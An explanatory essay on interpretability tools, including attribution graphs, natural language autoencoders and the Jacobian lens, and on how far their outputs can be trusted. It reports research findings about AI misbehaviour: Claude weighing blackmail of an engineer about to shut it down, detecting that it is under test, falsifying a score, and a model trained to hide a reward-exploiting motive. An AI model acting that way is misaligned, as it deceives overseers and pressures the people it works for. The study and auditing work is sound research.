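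Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by comparing the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with what happened when they removed the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many individual edges could still be wrong. The graphs also predicted the effects of a change well one layer later but much worse many layers later, especially the size of the effects, so readers should have less confidence in a long chain of arrows than in a short one.

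The evidence for the rhyming example is more mixed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that changing Claude's "rabbit" features affected the rhyme only when they changed them at the line break before the second line. They found such planning features in about half the poems they studied. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four small open models and didn't find it, although steering produced a broadly similar pattern of results. In the last test, Jacopin replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

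Bad transcoders can't explain that result, because the last test didn't use any. Small models may not plan their rhymes, or may plan them elsewhere, so Claude could still work as Anthropic described. But people who have read about Claude planning the rhyme "rabbit" can't assume that the small models on Neuronpedia plan rhymes the same way.

### What the graph can't show

Error nodes are sometimes only a minor problem, but they can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and Claude refused. They wanted to know what triggered the refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, because the transcoder had been trained on more ordinary text. Unfortunately, strange prompts like this are the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

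The original graphs also showed what information attention moved between tokens, but not why it moved information from those tokens rather than others. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the second, but not how Claude picked out the earlier word. This omission is more serious for multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph more or less showed that Claude said "B" because it attended to "B", but not why it attended to that option rather than the others.

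The graph also leaves out inactive features, though sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature having been switched off. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. That is why it will say which sport Michael Jordan plays but not which sport the fictional Michael Batkin plays. The researchers discovered this by comparing prompts about the two men. A graph for Jordan alone would have left out the inactive "can't answer" features.

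Finally, a graph explains only one prompt. In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a trace of a program's execution. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The transcoder can also break up patterns that run across many prompts. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using something like trigonometry, but the graphs show what look like entries in a lookup table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

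A success rate of a quarter isn't surprising when there are so many ways to fail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say the figure is rough. It also depends on which prompts they tried and what they found satisfying, so it is a poor guide to a visitor's chances with a random prompt on another model. All of the paper's case studies come from the successful quarter.

### Adding attention

Anthropic began to fix the attention problem within a few months. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention head, one of the parts that move information between tokens, decides where to look by multiplying two activations. One comes from the token that is looking and the other from the token it might look at. Since each activation is roughly a sum of features, the product splits into pairs:

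(a + b) × (c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd

The largest pairs show which combinations of features drew the head's attention. In the story, the heads that attended to "Sally" responded partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features on "Sally" for these heads only, Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested typical aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text for 1945. They seem to always favour correct answers, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice.

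This is an improvement, but for these graphs Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the effects that pass through the feedforward blocks no longer add up as simply. They also have no automatic way to identify why a head ignored the other tokens.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* let visitors make their own graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, had combined transcoders with Lorsa, which does for attention layers roughly what a transcoder does for feedforward blocks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In the graphs, circles are transcoder features and triangles are attention features. Clicking on a triangle shows which pairs of features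 determined where the model's attention went. Lin and colleagues announced the tool with a new version of the Dallas graph. In early May, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for studying attention heads one at a time.

### Can a visitor test a graph?

The software has let people change features from the start, but using it takes some programming. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that they want circuit tracing to be accessible regardless of technical experience, and they cite the Neuronpedia interface as the way to do it without code. For the first two months, visitors there could make a graph, read the labels, and pin and group features, but they could not steer features from the graph, which is the most direct way to test the hypotheses it offers.

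Neuronpedia added steering in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2-2B. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as if the model had stopped one step early. Suppressing the "Texas" group gave "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin then searched for a California feature that wasn't in the graph, added it, and got "Sacramento". A visitor can therefore repeat the main test from Anthropic's paper on a different model in a few minutes.

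Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, which seems right for "Sacramento". "Albany" is weaker evidence, because the hypothesis predicts only that the model will name some other capital, and steering almost any important feature strongly enough might change the answer. A careful visitor would also steer an unrelated group just as strongly to see whether the answer still changes. The interface doesn't require this check or a written prediction, and it lets people adjust the strength until they get the answer they hoped for.

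The bigger restriction is the choice of model. In 2026, the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the Python software index, listed more than a dozen models for people who run the software themselves, but mentioned steering on Neuronpedia only for Gemma-2-2B. Lin said in August 2025 that steering on Qwen3-4B would follow, and limited prompts to 64 tokens at the time. Visitors to Neuronpedia can also explore Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the experiments on Claude.

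Outside researchers have at least checked the general approach. In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings on open models. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, gets from Dallas to Austin both through an intermediate step for Texas and through a direct shortcut. The behaviours were often less exciting than Claude's, and some graphs contained oddities. When Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it found sensible features that favoured numbers above 11, but also one that favoured even numbers after an odd one, which doesn't help predict when a war ended.

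### Learning to read the graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warn that the graph interface is fairly complex and takes time to master. They present their main results as simplified diagrams so that readers don't have to use it. Readers who want to learn the interface now have a fair amount of teaching material.

The most approachable introduction is probably *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part YouTube series from August 2025 in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire explain what the graphs are and how to make and analyse them. *The Utility of Interpretability*, a long video interview on the Latent Space channel, includes a demonstration of the Neuronpedia tool, and there is a shorter video about steering. The software comes with a tutorial that reproduces some of Anthropic's findings on Google computers that are free to use, and with Gemma graphs that the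 developers have already grouped and labelled. Those labelled graphs are a good place to start because beginners can try the experiments before making the difficult choices about grouping.

Despite the title, the series seems aimed mostly at people who might do this research. Lin announced it in a newsletter alongside software libraries and a research fellowship, and didn't report any test of what viewers learned. Such a test would be easy with the Dallas graph. Viewers could predict Gemma's answer when someone suppresses the "capital" group, before they see the result. Those who have followed the arrows have a decent chance of saying "Texas", while those who remember only that the model "thinks in steps" might well guess another city.

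## Can a tool that puts a model's internal state into words be taken at its word?

Attribution graphs take practice to read, but in 2026 Anthropic released two tools that put a model's internal state into words. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to use. Both can reveal things that a model hasn't written, and visitors can try both on Neuronpedia with open models. When researchers can check a specific claim in the autoencoder's descriptions, it usually turns out to be wrong, so the descriptions are better treated as leads than as a transcript of the model's thoughts.

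### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with three copies of the model being studied. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The second, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the words, and writes four or five snippets of text. The third, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to reproduce the activation's list of numbers. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

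At first the copies are bad at this, because the verbaliser has never met an activation in the place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Then they trained the two together with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. For open models, each step goes roughly like this:

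1. Take an activation from the unchanged model.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an activation.
4. Measure the squared distance between each result and the original.
5. Adjust the verbaliser to make the better descriptions more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from Claude's guesses. In some early runs without the first stage of training, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

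Here is an example with invented numbers. The model is reading about a greyhound at a racetrack, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8).

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A text about dogs | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| A whippet wins a race | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.02 |
| A list of cities | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

The average error is 0.30, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the third less likely. The description with "whippet" gets the biggest reward, although the text doesn't mention a whippet. The word is false, but unlike "dogs", it indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about a slim racing dog.

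The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.4, an average error of 0.1 scores 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.3–0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it is true. They imagine a description whose first part links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and whose second part explains it as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might lower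 it very little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't dispute the basic point. They write that nothing in the training objective forces the text to be readable or even related to the activation. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how often the descriptions are true.

### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they expected the activations to hold particular information. The autoencoders' descriptions became more informative over training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one task. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

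Another example comes from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude's good behaviour is less reassuring if it suspects a test. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

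To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check each token's description. They counted a transcript if at least one description showed awareness of a test. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that they counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% from ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

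These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, checking 50 per transcript would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts. The researchers found false alarms at about that rate in coding conversations, where they flagged 2 of 50, and 26% is well above it. But they warn that the measure is only good for comparing tests, not for estimating how strongly Claude believes anything. The announcement omits this warning and states that the autoencoders "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The measure can also miss obvious cases, as it did on the blackmail test, where Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

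Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three indirect checks. They compared tests with real use, steered Claude towards and away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, though several of the differences from rewriting were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks. Their objection is a good reason not to say that Claude "believes" it is being tested, but it matters less to a safety team, because it is a problem for them if Claude behaves differently on artificial-looking prompts for any reason.

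The auditing benchmark has a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents then had to find the motive behind the habits. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

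This is a real improvement, even though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the choice of layer, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer didn't mention the motive. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so the motive in its descriptions may have come from its own weights as well as from the activation. The source needn't concern an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to anyone who treats the description as a report of what was in that one activation.

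### How often are the descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbaliser's claims about the text that Opus 4.6 was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. False claims usually fitted the subject of the text, as this one did. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and the quality of the writing declined.

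Smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions weren't supported by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

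One of their examples shows how a description can be wrong and still useful. The text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was about to give somebody's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A different reward, based on the whole range of activations that fit a description, slowed this increase and kept most of the usefulness.

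Zhang and Turner tested the link between truth and reconstruction more directly. They repeated Anthropic's training on a small Qwen model, but asked Claude to write false statements in the first stage instead of its best guesses. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were true. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

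Some of their other results are more encouraging. In one run, every one of Claude's guesses ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed the demand within 100 steps. So training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction, but not false statements that help with it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports the same pattern, using the reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against a copy of itself with one claim changed to something false. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this could easily be luck. The test also treats the verbaliser's original description as true. Given the error rates above, it often wouldn't be, so some of the comparisons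 may have been between two false claims.

There is also good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information a model has but doesn't give. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. They described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

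Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by rewarding verifiably true ones near the end of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be false but not very useful.

They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several tools for reading activations, including these autoencoders, help predict whether editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript. The test is close to the counterfactual one that Hase and Bansal gave their students, and its result suggests that even an accurate description of a model's internal state may not be enough to predict what the model will do next.

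### "Spider" on the way to "8"

The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced it in July, and Anthropic's companion post for the public, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the findings with conscious access in the brain.

The lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. For a given layer, the researchers work out how much a nudge to each number would change each number in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The grid of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt would mostly show how the model uses a concept in that one context. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is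 then:

word scores = the model's scoring table × averaged Jacobian × activation

Suppose an activation is (3, 1). On average, raising its first number by 1 changes the two final numbers by 0.1 and 0.9, and raising its second by 1 changes them by 0.8 and 0.2. The lens gives

first final number = 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1
second final number = 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9

If the model scores "the" by the first number and "spider" by the second, "spider" gets the higher score. An older method, the logit lens, scores the activation without applying the Jacobian. It would give "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a 1, because it treats the numbers as having the same meaning in every layer.

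Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the answer depended on it, they measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The answer changed to "6".

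This is the same kind of test as swapping Texas for California in an attribution graph, but it doesn't require a transcoder. On 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swapping animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping answers, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't already contain some "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

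A word on the list may still play no part in the task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether Claude was continuing the passage or naming a famous author who wrote in its language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Only the swap showed that the word mattered for naming the author but not for continuing the passage.

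The list also leaves a lot out. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it handles many names and phrases badly. A short list of words never accounts for more than about 10% of an activation's variance. Barez and colleagues note that the readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers, and noisy in the early ones.

Independent tests mostly support the basic method. *J-Space* (2026) repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens had a smaller advantage on the Italian model Minerva-7B. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where a word was present inside the model but missing from its answer. It found 25 with the Jacobian lens and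 21 with the logit lens. Interventions along the target words' directions corrected 11 answers, while the control interventions corrected none.

Detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scored the lens on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's way of reading the word list scored 0.531, and a longer list of relevant words raised this to 0.717. The lens's output therefore held some evidence of suspicion, but someone looking for the obvious words would have missed it. The averaging may also be too crude. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens improves when researchers use only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects, since the rest mainly add noise.

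### Easy to read, hard to check

A visitor who sees "blocks.24.hook_resid_post" on a feature dashboard knows straight away that they need help. A lay visitor can read a fluent sentence such as "the model suspects a test" without any training, so they have less reason to notice that it may be wrong. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it fits the research on people overestimating their understanding just after hearing an explanation.

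Anthropic's announcement encourages readers to take the tool at its word by introducing the autoencoder as a method that "does speak for itself—literally", in contrast to older tools whose outputs trained researchers have to interpret. Further down, it states that the explanations can be wrong and that invented details are easy to catch by checking the original text. That is true of a claim like "the text mentions a whippet", but visitors can't check a claim about what the model suspects or intends in this way, and those claims make the tool exciting. All the error rates above come from claims about the text, and nobody knows whether claims about the model's thinking are more or less accurate.

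The Jacobian lens leaves less room for invention because it applies a fixed formula and can't make up a story about a man's real name. But its output is harder to read, and the reader has to do more of the interpreting. If its list of words includes "fake" and "fictional", the model may suspect a test, or it may just have recognised that it is reading a story. A verbaliser would turn the same activation into a sentence that gives only one interpretation, perhaps the wrong one. Because a verbaliser is itself a language model, it can also infer things that weren't in the activation.

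Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer these concerns with corroboration. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, trusting claims more when they recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. They did this in their case studies:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
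- Claude reported the right answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph agreed.
- The descriptions suggested that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions. It switched to the new rhymes about half the time.

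These are good checks because none of them relies on the description being true. Whether the training data is faulty, for example, doesn't depend on what the description says. But Šekrst and Geld point out that corroboration is easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for secret goals and deception, where there is no known answer to compare with in a real model. The auditing benchmark avoids this problem only because Anthropic planted the motive itself. So for the hardest cases, the reply is a sound policy that researchers can't yet fully carry out.

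Visitors can do even less of this, since they can't inspect Claude's training data or steer Claude. Their one good option is Neuronpedia's page for the Jacobian lens, which lets them swap one word for another in an open model. A visitor can predict that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change the model's answer to "6", then check whether it does. The site warns that it is easy to intervene too strongly in small models, and that swapping in fewer layers can help.

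## What do comparisons with biology, brains and microscopes convey, and where do they mislead?

Few people will study an attribution graph, but many will hear that AI models have "thoughts", or that researchers have built a microscope to look inside them. These comparisons are often better than they seem, particularly when they tell people what kind of experiment the researchers did. They mislead mostly by making the tools seem more direct than they are, or by implying that there is somebody inside the model.

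### Grown like an organism

Anthropic opened its 2025 explainer by saying that people don't program models like Claude directly. Models learn their own strategies during training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the same year, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems are grown more than built, a bit like a plant or a bacterial colony. He credited the idea to his co-founder Chris Olah. In their paper on the "biology" of Claude, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compare training with evolution, which is also a simple process that produces intricate results.

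The comparison with biology gets the most important thing right, which is that researchers have to discover by experiment how the model works. Nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction telling Claude to get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, so nobody could look that step up. In a blog post, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, one reader found the framing apt because studying the model is more like exploring an organism that has "grown" than analysing a system with human-designed logic.

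But "grown" can make developers seem less in control than they are. They choose the network's design, its training data and the behaviour that training rewards. They can also make quite specific changes. In one experiment from its 2026 post on the global workspace, Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks, and words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared when the researchers read its activations.

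An organism also keeps developing, while a model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. Someone who takes the comparison literally might expect what they tell Claude to change the model itself.

### A microscope that researchers have to train

In its 2025 explainer, Anthropic also described its tools as a kind of microscope for AI. OpenAI had used the comparison in 2020, when it released Microscope, a website of pictures showing what activates the units of several image-recognition networks. That year Olah and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, the first in a series of essays about circuits in neural networks. *Zoom In* compared the new pictures of networks with the first views of cells, and suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism. Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire and argues for studying neurons, co-wrote the essay.

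The microscope comparison rightly encourages people to look closely at small parts before theorising about the whole. It also implies that the parts existed before anyone looked, which is less certain. Many of OpenAI's pictures were synthetic images that a program had adjusted until they activated a unit as strongly as possible, and none were photographs of anything in the network.

The newer tools are less like a microscope, because a sparse autoencoder has to learn its own dictionary of features before it can show anything. Larger dictionaries split Claude's San Francisco feature into several, which resembles seeing more parts of a cell through a stronger lens. A biologist has good reason to think those parts exist in the cell, but Claude may not use the divisions between the split features. Méloux and colleagues also warn that plausible features can turn up in untrained networks, which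 would be like seeing cells on an empty slide.

Biologists face a milder version of the problem. In the 1960s many believed that bacteria contained structures called mesosomes, which turned out to be artifacts of the chemicals used to prepare cells for the electron microscope. The microscope comparison therefore probably misleads biologists less than people who have only used a microscope at school. It fits Goodfire's neuron atlas better than a catalogue of learned features, because neurons are parts of the model.

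### A brain that researchers can record exactly

Some interpretability researchers describe their work as neuroscience. Jack Lindsey, a former neuroscientist, says in Anthropic's 2025 video *Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think* that he now does neuroscience on AI models.

The comparison with brains works well for experiments that change a model. Setting a feature to zero is like a lesion study, in which neurologists infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature on is like stimulating brain tissue with an electrode. The comparison is also a useful warning, because strong stimulation can produce effects that the tissue doesn't normally have, and a feature set to ten times its maximum may likewise do things it never does in ordinary use.

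Researchers can do much more to a model than to a brain, though. They can record every activation exactly, run the same prompt again with a single change, and undo the change afterwards. Neuroscientists record from a small sample of cells or measure averages over large groups of them, and they can never put a person's brain back into exactly the same state. When Anthropic's researchers swapped one concept for another inside Claude and watched its answers change, they did something that "remains a dream for neuroscientists", according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

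Amodei's essay compares the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan. Researchers have had a perfect record of the model's numbers from the start, but they don't know what most of them mean, and recording them more precisely wouldn't help. Readers who think of a brain scan may wrongly expect better tools to sharpen a blurry picture of the model.

Anthropic's 2026 post also describes patterns that "light up", a phrase borrowed from brain imaging. In a model, this means only that some measurement is high. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's activity, but the phrase suggests that the rest of the network is inactive.

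### Thoughts and a thinker

Anthropic called its 2025 explainer *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* and asked which language, if any, Claude uses "in its head". The 2026 post goes further and repeatedly refers to what Claude is thinking but not saying.

There is solid evidence for part of this. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby, so the pattern affected the answer rather than just tracking it. "Thought" is a natural word for something that is in the model before it appears in the output and that determines what the model writes next.

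The trouble is that the same vocabulary covers claims with much less evidence:

| Anthropic's wording | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| A word is "on its mind" | The activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write that word at some point |
| Claude has "privately noticed" that a blackmail scenario is staged | The lens lists "fake" and "fictional" before Claude has written anything |
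| The lens reveals Claude's "intentions" as it falsifies a score | The lens lists "manipulation" while Claude types the false values, and "realistic" while it decides to edit the file |

The wording in the first row is a fair abbreviation. The second row has some support beyond the list of words. When the researchers switched off "fake", "fictional" and related patterns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never did otherwise. Whatever those patterns represent, they probably affect how the model behaves. The third row relies more on interpretation. Anthropic thinks "realistic" likely reflects an intent to make the false data look plausible, but a model that had only registered that the numbers looked realistic might produce the same word.

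*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects several arguments against using mental vocabulary for AI in general. The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model perceives things. Others worry that such language leads people to overestimate AI systems and rely on them for serious decisions, such as identifying suspects from their faces. "Thought" is open to the same objection, since a thought normally belongs to someone who goes on existing between thoughts, and Claude computes nothing between messages.

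The best defence of mental words is that they are often the shortest description that leads to correct predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain a complex system: by its physical mechanism, by what it is designed to do, or by its beliefs and intentions. A person may reasonably use whichever works. From the sentence "Claude worked out that the animal was a spider", a reader can predict what should happen when researchers swap "spider" for "ant", which they couldn't do from a printout of the activations. Dehaene and Naccache add that the debate no longer has to rest on behaviour alone, because researchers can now look inside a model and find structured representations of concepts.

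Everyday mental language helps predict Claude's behavior in some cases but not others. It works when someone tells Claude not to think about something. The forbidden concept becomes more active than if nobody had mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. It fails on the Spanish passage, which Claude continued in Spanish even after researchers had swapped in "French". A person who thought the passage was French would have continued it in French. It also misleads about memory, because people lose a passing thought within seconds, while Claude can look up what it computed at any earlier point in the text.

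Mental words such as "thought" are reasonable shorthand for a step that researchers have tested by changing it. They are riskier when they describe motives or suspicions, because these are harder to test and readers are more likely to remember them. A plain alternative is usually available. For example, "spider was an intermediate step" is about as short as "Claude thought of a spider" and doesn't suggest a thinker.

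### A global workspace

The most ambitious comparison comes from the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, in which Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something like the global workspace described in an influential theory of consciousness. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons. The theory holds that specialised systems in the brain handle tasks such as vision and movement in parallel, mostly without awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these systems, and can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

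Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that their lens picks out J-space. To test whether one pattern could serve many purposes, they asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same swap from the "France" pattern to the "China" pattern each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If it had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have changed at most one answer. In another test, the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

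These are good reasons to think that some of Claude's representations have a special role. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts was Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He found this part of the case persuasive and replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He took no strong view on whether the result is analogous to a global workspace, and considered that the least interesting question.

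Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, looked at the name more closely. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims:

- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream works like the workspace in the theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

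They think the evidence is strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The third goes beyond the evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rest of Claude consists of distinct modules. Butlin and colleagues expect many readers to take the term "global workspace" as a claim about a single piece of machinery, though they don't object to the term itself.

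They also raise a problem with the evidence for broadcasting. In some parts of the network, about 100 times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones, which resembles a broadcasting hub. But the lens selects patterns for their influence on the model's output, so they could be unusually influential even if they had little else in common.

The lens's vocabulary also makes it hard to count how many ideas the workspace holds. It has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", though the model may have one concept for all three, and it may have no entry for "sheepdog". Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 active concepts at once, compared with three or four in most estimates of human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas across the layers.

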